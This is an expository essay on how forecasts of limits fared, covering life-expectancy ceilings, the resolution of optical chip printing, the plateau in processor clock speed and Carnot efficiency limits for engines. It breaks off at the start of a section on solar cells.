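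The study also estimated what share of newborns would reach 100. The highest figures were for Hong Kong, with 12.8% of girls and 4.4% of boys born in 2019. Healio's *advances in life expectancy have slowed with major gains implausible* (2024) quotes the researchers as saying it would be optimistic to expect 15% of women and 5% of men to reach 100 in most countries this century, unless drugs can slow ageing. The researchers calculated that if life expectancy had kept rising at the old pace, about one in five Japanese women would live past 120 and 6% would live to 150, a result Olshansky hoped readers would find ridiculous.

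His explanation is that ageing raises the risk of many diseases at once, so people saved from one soon die of another. If adult death rates double every eight years of age, as assumed earlier, abolishing a disease that causes a quarter of deaths at every age would add only about 3.3 years to life expectancy. This supports Olshansky's view that curing diseases one at a time brings modest gains. But cutting the remaining death rates by a quarter would add another 3.3 years, so equal proportional cuts bring equal gains. Later gains will be smaller if each further cut is harder to achieve, which is an empirical question.

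The 2024 results are good evidence that life expectancy is no longer rising by three years per decade. They are weaker evidence for a ceiling, because a population that gained even 0.1 years per year would gain ten years over a century. Olshansky also claims, in UIC Today's *Despite medical advances, life expectancy gains are slowing*, that our natural life expectancy is somewhere between 30 and 60 years and that medicine has provided the rest. If so, people have already exceeded the natural limit by decades, and knowing that limit doesn't help predict how much more medicine will add.

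Jdanov and Jasilionis (2024), two demographers at the Max Planck Institute for Demographic Research in Germany, replied in the same journal with *Optimistic versus pessimistic scenarios for future life expectancy*. They agreed that further progress would be difficult but argued that forecasters should also consider more optimistic scenarios, citing the historical record and groups within countries that live longer than the national average. If life expectancy in those groups is still rising, a national slowdown might have little to do with biology.

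### The dispute over maximum age

In 2016 Xiao Dong, Brandon Milholland and Jan Vijg argued that the human lifespan has a limit below 125 years, partly because the highest age at death reported each year seemed to have stopped rising after about 1995. Newman and Easteal (2017), in *The dynamic upper limit of human lifespan*, repeated the analysis and traced the apparent plateau to a change in the sample. France and the United States were home to 62% of the verified people over 110 who were alive in 2007, but the database covered neither country after 2003. Within each of the four countries in the sample, ages at death among the very oldest were still rising. In a second database the highest age fell after 1995, but the decline was no longer statistically significant when they excluded Jeanne Calment, who died in France at 122, the oldest age researchers have verified.

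Newman and Easteal suggest that one could argue for a limit of about 130, though they advise caution and do not rule out a higher one. They get such limits by extending the rise in the yearly probability of death until it reaches 100%. Wilmoth points out that a death rate can keep rising exponentially without ever making death certain at any age, and that too few people live past 110 for death rates beyond that age to be reliable.

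None of this is much evidence about life expectancy, which could rise by ten years without anyone outliving Calment. Vijg nevertheless told Scientific American that his 2016 paper had reached the same conclusion as Olshansky's study, although his paper was about the oldest individuals and Olshansky's was mainly about averages.

### Slower gains for people born after 1938

Olshansky relied on period life expectancy, as did Oeppen and Vaupel. Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas (2025), in *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains*, instead estimated how long people born between 1939 and 2000 will live. They studied 23 rich countries with low death rates, combining recorded deaths with forecasts for the rest of each cohort's life. They used six models to avoid depending on one. Four forecast death rates by calendar year and then follow each cohort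 through those years as it ages, while the other two forecast from the cohorts' own death patterns.

For people born from 1900 to 1938, life expectancy in the leading country rose by 0.46 years with each birth year. If that had continued, people born in 1980 would have been the first to live to 100 on average. All six methods forecast that the rise will slow to between 0.22 and 0.29 years per birth year for later cohorts, and that no cohort will live to 100 on average. They also forecast a slowdown in the median country, from 0.48 to between 0.20 and 0.27.

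These new rates measure gains in cohort life expectancy per birth year, so the correct comparison is with the earlier cohort rate of 0.46. Compared with that rate, the pace has fallen by between 37% and 52%. The new rates are close to Oeppen and Vaupel's 0.243, but that figure is a gain in period life expectancy per calendar year, so the similarity does not show that the old trend has continued.

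Gains in life expectancy have slowed mostly because childhood deaths, which cannot fall below zero, are already so rare in rich countries that preventing more of them barely raises the average. If one baby in ten dies soon after birth and the others live to 70 on average, life expectancy is 63, and saving every baby would add seven years. If only one in 250 dies and the others live to 85, saving every baby would add about four months.

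Andrade and colleagues measured this effect for Switzerland, which is often the leading country in their forecasts. The table gives the average number of years that each age group added to life expectancy from one birth year to the next. The last column assumes that future death rates fall twice as fast as forecast.

| Age | Born 1900–1938 | Born 1939–2000 | Share of slowdown | Born 1939–2000, improvement doubled |
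|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 0.24 | 0.07 | 54% | 0.07 |
| 5 to 20 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 16% | 0.01 |
| 20 to 40 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 18% | 0.01 |
| 40 to 60 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 7% | 0.03 |
| Over 60 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 5% | 0.21 |
| All ages | 0.52 | 0.20 | 100% | 0.32 |

Ages below 20 account for 70% of the slowdown, and that part does not depend on forecasts, because even the youngest people in the study have already lived through those ages. This also explains why doubling future improvement does not restore the old pace. Nearly all of the extra gain comes after age 60, where the yearly contribution rises to 0.21, almost twice what it was for the earlier cohorts, but the total is still only 0.32.

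The forecasts for older ages are less certain. Andrade and colleagues tested five of their methods on people born from 1919 to 1938, whose life expectancy is already known, and several underestimated it. The least accurate, the widely used Lee–Carter method, was wrong by an average of 2.37 years. Its forecasts for the next twenty cohorts fall 3.01 years short of the old trend, so an error of the same size would explain most of that gap. The most accurate method was wrong by only 0.36 years and still forecasts a gap of 2.75 years. The slowdown therefore looks real, though its size is uncertain.

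Overall life expectancy has not saturated, although child survival has. If life expectancy kept rising by 0.22 to 0.29 years per birth year from the 1939 cohort to the 2000 cohort, it would increase by another 13 to 18 years. Andrade and colleagues say that their results are not evidence for or against a biological limit. Their doubling test also covers only one faster rate of progress, and a treatment that delayed ageing could in principle reduce death rates by more.

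### The regions where people live longest

If gains in life expectancy were slowing because people were near a biological limit, the slowdown should appear first where people live longest. *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity* (Bonnet, Alliger and colleagues, 2026) provides a good test, using data from 450 regions in 13 Western European countries between 1992 and 2019. It compares the tenth of regions with the highest period life expectancy in each year to the tenth with the lowest. The table gives the average gains in days per year.

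| Regions | 1992–1999 | 2000–2009 | 2010–2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women, leading tenth | 60 | 66 | 44 |
| Women, all regions | 72 | 68 | 40 |
| Women, lowest tenth | 94 | 75 | 39 |
| Men, leading tenth | 90 | 97 | 77 |
| Men, all regions | 101 | 100 | 65 |
| Men, lowest tenth | 129 | 106 | 59 |

The slowdown was greatest in the regions with the lowest life expectancy, which were furthest from any possible limit. In the 1990s these regions had been catching up, and eastern Germany gained especially fast after the fall of the Berlin Wall. By the 2010s they were gaining more slowly than the leading regions, and the gap had begun to widen again.

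Bonnet and colleagues describe progress in the leading regions as "remarkably stable". That description fits men, whose life expectancy rose by 77 days per year in the 2010s, close to the 81 days per year of Oeppen and Vaupel's line for men. It fits women less well, because their gains fell by about a quarter between the 1990s and the 2010s, to 44 days per year. This is about half the 89 days per year on the line for women, a pace that had held for a century and a half.

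The regions that led in the 1990s have slowed, and the leading group kept gaining partly because other regions replaced them, as happened with the leading countries in the historical record. Tracking whichever regions lead is the right way to look for a ceiling, since a biological limit should hold back whoever is in front. But people move between regions more easily than between countries. The western part of inner London rose from 132nd to first for men between 2005 and 2019, and from 247th to 15th for women. If healthy, well-paid people moved in and poorer people moved out, part of that rise could have happened without anyone living longer.

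The ages at which progress slowed are also hard to reconcile with a biological limit. For women aged 55 to 74, the probability of dying fell by 2.1% per year in the 1990s but only 0.7% per year in the 2010s. The decline barely slowed among those aged 75 to 84, though a limit set by ageing should affect the older group first. In parts of Germany, the risk of dying between 55 and 74 rose before the pandemic, but it kept falling in northern Italy and Switzerland. Bonnet and colleagues link the rise among women in western Germany to smoking, which became common there later than in other countries.

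National data suggest similar causes. According to *Changing life expectancy in European countries 1990–2021*, gains slowed after 2011 in every country studied except Norway, as progress against heart disease and cancer weakened. Obesity increased throughout the period. These causes can hold life expectancy down for decades, but governments and doctors can address them.

### The newest records

Record female life expectancy is now well below its earlier trend. It was almost 85 years in about 2000, and a gain of 0.243 years per year would have raised it to about 91 by 2025. Japanese women reached 87.33 that year, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Average Life Expectancy Rises in 2025*, which puts their average gain since 2000 at about 0.1 years per year. The pandemic explains only part of the shortfall. In 2020, before it fell, Japanese women's life expectancy was 87.71, already more than two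 years below the trend.

Hong Kong, which rankings of countries often leave out, has done better. Macau Post Daily's *Macau’s life expectancy reaches 83.5 years in 2025* puts Hong Kong's 2025 life expectancy at 88.7 years for women and 83.3 for men. Women's life expectancy there fell to 86.8 in 2022, during the pandemic, then rose to a record 88.4 by 2024, according to The Star's *Why has Hong Kong women’s life expectancy hit record high* (2025). But even Hong Kong is about two years below the line for women.

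In 2002 Oeppen and Vaupel argued that if life expectancy were close to a maximum, the rise in record life expectancy should be slowing, and that it was not. It is slowing now, which by their test strengthens the case for a nearby ceiling. But the test is not conclusive, because a slowdown can be temporary. Wilmoth describes how American death rates almost stopped falling between about 1954 and 1968, especially for men, once antibiotics had achieved most of what they could against infectious disease. Then deaths from heart disease began to drop, and rapid progress resumed.

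Forecasts that assumed little further progress and forecasts that extended the old trend have both done poorly so far. In 1997 the Japanese government predicted that life expectancy for both sexes together would be 82.95 years in 2050. Oeppen and Vaupel preferred a projection based on the decline in death rates since 1950, which gave 90.91. The midpoint of the 2025 figures for men and women is 84.3, so Japan has passed the government's forecast at least 25 years early. To reach 90.91 by 2050, life expectancy would have to rise by 0.26 years per year, more than twice as fast as it has risen for Japanese women since 2000.

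## Computer chips: printing resolution and clock speed

Unlike Louis Dublin's maximum life expectancy of 64.75 years, the limit on printing computer chips with light has a basis in physics, because the wavelength of light restricts how fine a pattern a lens can project. In the late 1970s, industry experts calculated that light could not print features smaller than about 1.44 micrometres. (A micrometre is a thousandth of a millimetre, or 1,000 nanometres.) Chipmakers now use light to print features about a hundredth of that size.

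Forecasters made the opposite mistake about clock speed, the rate at which a processor carries out its steps. They expected it to keep climbing, but its growth nearly stopped around 2004.

### How light prints a circuit

Chipmakers coat a wafer, a thin disc of silicon, with a light-sensitive chemical called a resist. They then shine light through a mask, a template of the circuit pattern, and a lens projects the image onto the resist. They strip away the exposed parts, and the remaining pattern guides the next step, such as depositing a layer of metal. In the early 1990s they repeated this up to twenty times for a single chip, lining up each layer precisely with the one before.

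Light spreads out as it passes through the fine openings of a mask, so no lens can focus it to a perfect point. The smallest feature that a machine can print is

resolution = k₁ × wavelength / numerical aperture

A smaller number is better. The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens brings to the wafer. It equals *n* sin θ, where θ is half the angle of the cone and *n* is the refractive index of the medium between the lens and the wafer. The factor k₁ covers everything else, including the resist's chemistry, the mask's design and how well the chipmaker controls the process.

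A wider cone has a cost. The depth of focus, which is the margin of height within which the image stays sharp, is

depth of focus = k₂ × wavelength / (numerical aperture)²

with k₂ equal to about 0.5. Doubling the aperture halves the size of the smallest feature but cuts the depth of focus to a quarter, and a wafer that is slightly out of place then gets a blurred pattern.

### The limit of 1.44 micrometres

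Henderson (1994), in *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary*, traced where the experts' limit came from and why it failed. She interviewed more than a hundred people in the industry and collected figures on every development project from 1962 to 1986. In the late 1970s, experts believed that k₁ was about 1.0, that the aperture could not go much above 0.167, and that wavelengths below about 240 nanometres would be too difficult to use. The formula then gives

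1.0 × 240 / 0.167 = 1,440 nanometres, or 1.44 micrometres

Machines at the time used light with a wavelength of 436 nanometres and could print features of 2.6 micrometres, so it seemed that light could shrink features by less than another factor of two. Experts expected X-rays or electron beams, which have much shorter wavelengths, to replace light before the end of the 1980s. IBM alone invested more than a billion dollars in X-ray printing.

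Physics supplied the form of the equation, but the experts filled in all three numbers from their own experience. They had two reasons for an aperture of 0.167. The leading machines focused light with mirrors, which engineers found very hard to build with a larger aperture, and the experts thought that the alternative, glass lenses, was a mature technology with little room to improve. Chipmakers also wanted a depth of focus three times the resolution. With k₁ at 1.0, that requirement gives

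0.5 × wavelength / (aperture)² = 3 × wavelength / aperture

and therefore an aperture of 0.5/3, or 0.167, whatever the wavelength.

The first reason proved wrong almost immediately. Machines with glass lenses came on the market in 1978, and by 1980 it was clear that chipmakers would buy them. Nikon and Canon, which had long experience in optics, soon entered the business and made a series of breakthroughs in lens design.

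Chipmakers learned to work with a shallower depth of focus, which made larger lenses useful. Leading factories could eventually work with a depth of focus about equal to the resolution, which allowed apertures up to 0.5. At a wavelength of 240 nanometres, this reduced the depth of focus they needed from 4.3 micrometres to 0.48 and lowered the resolution limit to 0.48 micrometres.

Better resists, finer alignment and tighter control of production also lowered k₁, to about 0.8 in factories and 0.5 or less in research. A k₁ of 0.5 halves the limit again, to 0.24 micrometres. By the time Henderson wrote, experts had agreed on a new limit of about 0.2 micrometres, which she calculated the industry would reach within three or four years.

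The figure of 1.44 micrometres was therefore a design limit, although the experts had calculated it with a formula from physics. Henderson thinks they had worked with one kind of machine for so long that they mistook what its parts and users could currently do for what was possible. She also points out that if X-ray machines had arrived on schedule, historians could plausibly have explained the end of optical printing by saying that it had run out of shorter wavelengths. A stated limit can go untested when companies believe it and invest elsewhere, as Clayton Christensen had noticed among makers of disk drives.

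In this case the rival technology, X-ray lithography, was late. Optical machines shrank the image of the mask, typically by a factor of five, but the pattern on an X-ray mask had to be as small as the finished one, which made the mask fragile and hard to produce. The first X-ray machines were meant to print features of 1 to 1.5 micrometres, but by 1994 an X-ray machine would have had to reach about 0.1 micrometres to be worth buying.

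### Gordon Moore's doubts

Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, predicted in 1965 that the number of components on a chip would double every year for a decade, and in 1975 he revised this to every two years. Versions of that forecast are known as Moore's law. In a talk to lithography engineers, *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law* (Moore 1995), he doubted that they would be comfortable printing 0.18-micrometre features with conventional optics, and he saw no way for conventional optics to go further. He admitted that "some of us said this about the one micron level", but he thought that this time there were fundamental problems with materials, because almost everything absorbs light at the wavelengths engineers would need.

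Engineers later printed features about a fifth of that size with ultraviolet light and lenses. Their optics were less conventional than Moore had in mind, since they included water and deliberately distorted masks, so his statement is not simply false. But anyone who took 0.18 micrometres as the limit of optical printing would have been far off.

Moore was more worried about rising costs. A production tool that cost about $12,000 in 1968 would soon cost $12 million, and a factory about $3 billion. He also showed that the industry could not keep outgrowing the economy. It accounted for about 0.1% of world output in 1986, and on its current trend it would reach 1% by about 2005, 10% by about 2025 and 100% by the middle of the century. He expected growth to slow and said a share much above 1% would surprise him.

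That economic forecast has held up better than his optical one. The Business Times' *ASML extends chipmaking dominance as customers embrace High NA* describes semiconductors in 2026 as a trillion-dollar industry, which is roughly 1% of world output and far below 10%. His argument ended at a limit that is true by definition, since no industry can exceed 100% of output. That limit showed only that the trend had to bend before the middle of the century, and the 1% was his own judgement.

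### From immersion to extreme ultraviolet

In the 2000s, chipmakers used lasers with a wavelength of 193 nanometres. The numerical aperture cannot exceed 1 in air, but engineers reached 1.35 with a technique called immersion, in which they filled the gap between the lens and the wafer with water, which bends light more strongly than air.

They also lowered k₁ almost as far as it can go. The finest repeating pattern that a lens can project has a spacing of half the wavelength divided by the aperture. Each line takes up half of that spacing, so k₁ cannot go below 0.25 in a single exposure. With a wavelength of 193 nanometres and an aperture of 1.35, the narrowest possible line is about 36 nanometres wide. *FAB Expectations*, an article from about 2008 by SPIE, the international optics society, puts the practical limit at about 37 nanometres.

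*Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (Markov, 2014) reviews the limits that physics and mathematics place on computers. Markov calculates from the diffraction of light that 193-nanometre lasers have a printing limit of 69 nanometres, which should have ruled out 65-nanometre features. Chipmakers went well below that, so he concludes that "some limits are formulated to be broken". But the 69 nanometres is better read as the smallest spacing between neighbouring lines, in which case a single exposure can print lines half that wide without breaking any physical law.

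To go finer still, chipmakers split a dense pattern between two or more masks and print them one after another. Each exposure obeys the floor, but the combined pattern is denser than any one exposure could produce. The price is extra work. According to Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined*, the generation of chips called "7 nm" takes up to 34 patterning steps this way, against nine with extreme ultraviolet light. (The names of generations no longer give the size of anything on the chip.)

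Extreme ultraviolet light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Glass and air absorb it, so the machines use mirrors and a vacuum. The industry had expected the technology as early as 2004, according to IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore’s Law*, but chipmakers did not use it in volume until the late 2010s. The newest version, High NA, raises the numerical aperture from 0.33 to 0.55.

The table uses the same formula in every row. For immersion and standard extreme ultraviolet, k₁ is the value that gives the published resolution. The last row assumes that High NA machines achieve the same k₁ as standard extreme ultraviolet machines.

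| Machine or forecast | Wavelength (nm) | Aperture | k₁ | Resolution (nm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines of the late 1970s | 436 | 0.167 | 1.0 | 2,600 |
| Limit forecast in the late 1970s | 240 | 0.167 | 1.0 | 1,440 |
| The same, with larger lenses | 240 | 0.50 | 1.0 | 480 |
| The same, with better resists as well | 240 | 0.50 | 0.5 | 240 |
| Immersion | 193 | 1.35 | 0.26 | 37 |
| Extreme ultraviolet | 13.5 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 13 |
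| High NA extreme ultraviolet | 13.5 | 0.55 | 0.32 | 8 |

Immersion machines print features 39 times smaller than the limit forecast in the late 1970s. The aperture contributed a factor of 8.1 to that gain, k₁ a factor of 3.8 and the wavelength only 1.24. The experts had treated the wavelength as the variable that mattered and the other two as nearly fixed, so they misjudged which variables had the most room to improve.

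The next step, from 37 to 13 nanometres, came from replacing the old technology rather than extending it, because extreme ultraviolet uses a different light source and different optics. The wavelength fell by a factor of 14, but engineers lost much of the benefit because they had to return to mirrors with a small aperture. The experts of the 1970s correctly predicted that something with a much shorter wavelength would eventually take over, but they expected it about thirty years too early. In the meantime, the old method improved far more than they had thought possible.

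Extreme ultraviolet machines have still only partly replaced immersion machines. Tom's Hardware reports that in 2025 ASML, the Dutch company that makes all extreme ultraviolet machines, shipped 48 of them and 131 immersion machines, which still print most of the layers on an advanced chip.

High NA has only just entered production. In July 2026, ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026) announced that Intel was using it for certain layers of some of its laptop processors. The Next Web's *ASML’s $400M chipmaking machine just shipped its first laptop processors* notes that the older machines can print those layers too. In September, ASML (2026) reported that Intel had processed more than a million wafers on High NA machines, including those used for testing and research. Samsung and SK Hynix plan to use the machines in production from 2028,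 and TSMC from 2030.

High NA machines print features about 40% smaller than standard extreme ultraviolet machines but cost about twice as much, at $400 million each. In *High NA EUV chips near production, but economics will be the pacemaker*, Huang (2026) counts ten High NA systems at four customers and argues that adoption now depends less on the optics than on whether chipmakers can justify the cost. By 1995, Moore had come to expect cost to slow progress, though this has happened at sizes much smaller than 0.18 micrometres.

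### Why clock speed stopped rising

A processor works in time with a clock, a signal that ticks at a regular rate. Intel's 386 ran at 16 megahertz, or 16 million ticks a second, in 1985. By the end of 2004 the fastest Pentium 4 ran at 3.8 gigahertz, about 240 times as fast. Twenty years later, Intel's Core i9-14900KS could reach 6.2 gigahertz in short bursts, only 1.6 times as fast as the Pentium 4. If clock speeds had kept growing at the earlier pace, it would have run at hundreds of gigahertz.

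Forecasters did not expect this. Markov recalls that the industry's roadmap, a consensus forecast that experts revise every few years, at first predicted 10 gigahertz for a generation of chips that ran at 3 to 4. In 2004 Intel abruptly cancelled a 4-gigahertz processor because it would have needed awkward cooling.

For decades, engineers had been able to raise the clock rate because smaller transistors use less power. Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974), in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET’s with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, worked out how to shrink a transistor without changing the strength of the electric fields inside it. The designer divides every dimension and every voltage by the same factor κ and multiplies the concentration of added impurities in the silicon by κ. This is known as Dennard scaling. The power that a transistor uses in switching is roughly

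power ∝ C × V² × f

where *C* is its capacitance (the charge it stores per volt), *V* is the voltage and *f* is how often it switches. Under Dennard scaling, *C* and *V* both fall by a factor of κ. The smaller transistor can switch κ times as fast, so its power falls by κ². Its area also falls by κ², so the power per square millimetre stays the same.

Dennard and colleagues tested their rules with κ = 5, shrinking the transistor's insulating layer from 100 nanometres to 20 and its current-carrying channel from about 5 micrometres to 1. At that scale, 25 times as many transistors fit in the same area, and all of them can switch five times as fast without producing more heat. If the voltage had stayed the same while everything else shrank and sped up, the same area would have produced 25 times as much heat.

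A transistor is off when the voltage on its gate, the electrode that controls it, is below a threshold, but a little current still leaks through. Below the threshold, the current falls exponentially as the voltage drops, at a rate that depends on temperature and not on size, so this rate did not change as transistors shrank. In an ideal transistor at room temperature, each 60-millivolt reduction in the threshold increases the leakage tenfold. Designers can therefore lower the threshold only so far before idle transistors waste too much power. If they lower the supply voltage without lowering the threshold, the transistors switch more slowly.

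Dennard and colleagues recognized this problem in 1974. They noted that dividing the absolute temperature by κ too would in principle fix it, but for κ = 5 the chip would have to run at about 60 kelvin (−213 °C), and the cold would upset the other scaling rules. They wrote that for a device at room temperature, one has to accept that leakage does not scale.

Horowitz, Alon and colleagues show in *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* (2005) that processors ran at 5 volts until the mid-1990s. The voltage then fell in step with feature size until the 130-nanometre generation, after which it hardly fell. By then, leakage had become large enough to matter in the power budget.

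Leakage was only one cause of the plateau. Designers had been doubling the clock rate with each generation, much faster than transistors were speeding up, partly by dividing the work into shorter steps so that the chip did less on each tick. As a result, power per unit of area had risen thirtyfold in about two decades, even though voltages were falling. The growth in clock speed that forecasters extrapolated therefore depended partly on chips producing more heat per unit of area, which they could tolerate only up to a limit, so it could not have continued at that rate even under perfect Dennard scaling.

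### Parallel processors

Designers responded by putting several processors, called cores, on one chip. Horowitz and colleagues explain that two units running at half speed can do as much work as one at full speed while using less power. Suppose that halving the clock rate lets a designer lower the voltage by 30%. Each unit then uses 0.5 × 0.7², or about 25%, of the original power, and the pair uses 49%. Smaller transistors make room for the second unit, so progress in printing remained useful after clock speeds stopped rising. In IEEE Spectrum in 2015, the lithographer Chris Mack attributed much of the previous decade's performance gains to multiple cores.

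Clock speed is thus a case in which designers shifted to another variable. They still wanted faster clocks, unlike the military planners who lost interest in larger bombs, but they turned to parallel processing because raising clock speeds further would have produced too much heat.

Extra cores are an imperfect substitute for faster clock speeds. If a tenth of a program has to run one step at a time, extra cores can't make the whole program more than ten times as fast. Programs that divide easily, such as web searches, gained a great deal from parallel hardware, while those made of long chains of dependent steps gained much less. Someone who measured progress by clock speed in 2015 would have concluded that computers had nearly stopped improving, which was wrong for the first kind of program but much closer to the truth for the second.

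### What a derived limit excludes

Physicists have derived limits on computing that engineers are far from reaching. Under Landauer's principle (1961), erasing one bit of information at temperature *T* releases at least *kT* ln 2 of energy as heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant. Markov puts this at 2.85 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. If a chip had a billion logic gates and each erased a bit four billion times a second, the minimum would be about a hundredth of a watt. A real chip like this might use 100 watts, about ten thousand times as much. The limit applies only to computers that erase information, and researchers have built exotic circuits at 4 kelvin that avoid erasure and use less energy than Landauer's minimum.

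Markov calls limits like this one loose, meaning they are correct but too distant to affect practical machines. He cites two estimates from basic physics that give Moore's law another 150 and 600 years. The industry's 2014 estimate, based on engineering and cost, was 10 to 20 years. The lower end of that range has passed, and chipmakers are still ordering machines to print smaller features.

A tighter limit, on parallel computing, follows from the finite speed of signals, which Platt had pointed to in 1965. Suppose that computing units of a fixed size fill a flat chip and that a signal passes from one unit to its neighbour in one step. In *t* steps, at most about *t*² units are close enough to influence the final answer, and each performs at most *t* operations, so at most about *t*³ operations can contribute to the answer. A task that takes a single processor *T* operations must then take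 at least about the cube root of *T* steps, however many processors share it. In a solid block of processors, the minimum is the fourth root. For a task of a trillion operations, the minimum is about 10,000 steps on a flat chip and 1,000 in a block. The limit does not rule out a different method that solves the problem with fewer operations.

Clock speed is closer to this limit than to Landauer's. At 5 gigahertz, light travels about 6 centimetres between ticks, which Markov notes is close to the size of a chip. Signals in real wires are slower. At the hundreds of gigahertz that the old trend implied, light would travel less than a millimetre between ticks. A clock that fast could not have synchronized a whole chip, even if engineers could remove the heat.

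A derived limit therefore rules out any result beyond it as long as its conditions hold, but engineers may never get close to it. In 2004 the energy limits of physics left room for enormous improvement, yet heat and leakage in ordinary silicon transistors stopped clock speeds from rising. An online comment, *Did the industry predict these problems and their consequences?*, argues that people in the industry had known about leakage long before it became critical but were much less sure whether anyone would find a way around it. Engineers had found a way around the 1.44-micrometre limit on printing, and according to Markov, the roadmap's forecast of 10 gigahertz depended on solutions that nobody had yet developed. To tell the two cases apart in advance, a forecaster would have had to know that lenses, resists and working practices could all improve, but that the thermal behaviour of electrons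 would stay the same in any ordinary silicon transistor at room temperature.

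## Engines and solar cells: efficiency limits set by physics

An engine's efficiency is the share of heat it turns into work, so it cannot exceed 100%. The best gas-fired power stations now reach about 64%, roughly a hundred times the efficiency of the steam engines that pumped water out of English coal mines in the 1760s. No later engine can repeat that gain, because 100% is only 1.56 times today's best.

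Physics also sets a lower limit for each engine, and that limit has risen as engineers have built hotter engines.

### Carnot's limit

An engine takes heat from something hot, turns part of it into work and gives up the rest to something colder, such as a river or the air. In 1824 the French engineer Sadi Carnot argued that the most work an engine can get from a given amount of heat depends only on the two temperatures. His argument uses an ideal engine that can also run backwards. When the same amount of work drives it in reverse, it carries the same amounts of heat the other way, from cold to hot.

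Suppose this reversible engine turns 25% of its heat into work, and an inventor claims that a new engine turns 30% into work between the same temperatures. From 100 units of heat, the inventor's engine would produce 30 units of work and pass 70 units of heat to the cold side. Those 30 units of work could drive the reversible engine backwards, which would then take 90 units of heat from the cold side and deliver 120 to the hot side. Together, the two machines would move 20 units of heat from cold to hot with no outside help. Heat never does this by itself, so the inventor must be wrong, whatever materials and fluids the new engine uses.

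Rudolf Clausius and Lord Kelvin put the argument on a sound footing in the 1850s. In its modern form, the limit is

maximum efficiency = 1 − T_cold / T_hot

with both temperatures in kelvin, which count from absolute zero (0 °C is 273 K). The formula follows from the fact that the heat a reversible engine gives up and the heat it takes in have the same ratio as the two temperatures. An engine running between 400 K and 300 K must give up at least three quarters of its heat, which leaves a quarter for work. Reaching 100% would require a cold side at absolute zero or an infinitely hot source.

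Thomas Newcomen's engine, first built in 1712, used steam at about 100 °C, or 373 K. With surroundings at 15 °C, or 288 K, the limit is

1 − 288/373 = 23%

In a modern gas turbine, burning gas reaches the blades at about 1,600 °C, or 1,873 K, and the limit is

1 − 288/1,873 = 85%

### From Newcomen's engine to combined-cycle plants

Eighteenth-century engineers compared engines by their "duty", the number of pounds of water an engine could raise one foot with a bushel of coal. John Smeaton tested Newcomen engines around Newcastle in 1769 and found an average duty of about 5.59 million. A bushel of coal there weighed 84 pounds, so if the coal held 30 megajoules per kilogram, the engines turned about 0.66% of its heat into useful work.

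Newcomen's engine wasted most of its steam because it heated and cooled the same cylinder on every stroke. James Watt condensed the steam in a separate vessel so that the cylinder could stay hot, and by the late 1770s his engines had a duty of about 20 million, or an efficiency of a little over 2%. Watt's steam was hardly hotter than Newcomen's, so Carnot's limit barely changed. The Cornish engineers who followed him used hotter steam at higher pressure and let it expand further. In an 1835 trial, one of their engines reached a duty of 125 million, or about 13%.

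Combined-cycle plants run two engines on the same heat. A gas turbine burns the fuel, and its exhaust is still hot enough to boil water for a steam turbine. If the gas turbine turns 43% of the heat into work and the steam turbine recovers 37% of the remaining 57%, the plant's total efficiency is 64%. The Keadby 2 power station in England has reached about this efficiency.

The table uses a cold-side temperature of 15 °C in every row. The measured efficiencies include boiler losses, which Carnot's limit leaves out.

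| Engine | Highest temperature | Carnot's limit | Measured efficiency | Share of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomen engines, 1769 | 100 °C | 23% | 0.66% | 3% |
| Watt engines, late 1770s | 100 °C | 23% | just over 2% | about 10% |
| Cornish engine, 1835 trial | about 140 °C | 30% | 13% | about 44% |
| Best coal-fired steam plants | about 600 °C | 67% | about 47% | 70% |
| Best combined-cycle plants | about 1,600 °C | 85% | about 64% | 76% |

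Carnot's formula sets a physical limit on an engine's efficiency based on its temperatures, and no engine has ever exceeded it. For Newcomen's engine the formula gives 23%, which was a limit of his design because it depended on the temperature of his steam. The best modern plants reach nearly three times that efficiency. Anyone who had treated 23% as the limit for all engines would have made the same mistake as the experts who calculated a limit of 1.44 micrometres for printing chips.

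Much of the later progress came from making engines that survive higher temperatures. The nickel alloys in turbine blades would melt at 1,600 °C, so manufacturers coat the blades with ceramic and blow cooler air through channels inside them. The gas can therefore be hotter than the metal's melting point, which is a ceiling only for blades without this protection.

Hotter engines can't bring much more, however. Raising the gas temperature from 1,600 °C to 2,000 °C would lift Carnot's limit only from 85% to 87%. Going from 64% to 85% would be an improvement by a factor of 1.3, and even a perfect engine would improve on today's best by only 1.56. The gain since Smeaton's tests has been a factor of about 97, which is more than six doublings, and less than one doubling remains. (Power-plant efficiencies usually leave out the heat carried away by water vapour in the exhaust. Counting it would reduce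 64% to about 58% and leave slightly more room.)

The real margin is probably smaller still, because a gas turbine doesn't receive all its heat at its highest temperature. Air leaves the compressor at around 450 °C, and the burning fuel then heats it to 1,600 °C. For steady heating between two temperatures, Carnot's formula needs the average

(T₂ − T₁) / ln(T₂/T₁)

If an engine takes in heat between 723 K and 1,873 K, the effective average temperature of heat intake is about 1,208 K, which gives an efficiency limit of 76% instead of 85%. The best plants already reach 84% of this lower limit, so their efficiency can rise by a factor of at most 1.19 unless designers change how the engine takes in heat.

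Measuring efficiency by the heat needed per unit of work still leaves no room for another hundredfold gain. The engines Smeaton tested needed about 150 units of heat to deliver one unit of work. The best plants need 1.56 and a perfect engine would need 1, so the best plants already achieve most of the fuel savings possible from better engines.

A fuel cell avoids Carnot's limit because it makes electricity directly from a chemical reaction, without first turning the fuel's energy into heat. Its own limit is about 83% for hydrogen at room temperature. This is one reason to check the conditions of a physical limit before applying it to every way of achieving a purpose, such as getting electricity from fuel. But nobody expects any device to turn more than 100% of a fuel's energy into electricity, so fuel cells can't much change the factor by which efficiency could still improve.

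### The limit for one light-absorbing material

Carnot's limit is little help in judging solar cells. With the sun's surface at about 5,800 K and the cell at 300 K, the limit is 95%, far above what any solar cell achieves. The way a single material absorbs light sets a much lower limit.

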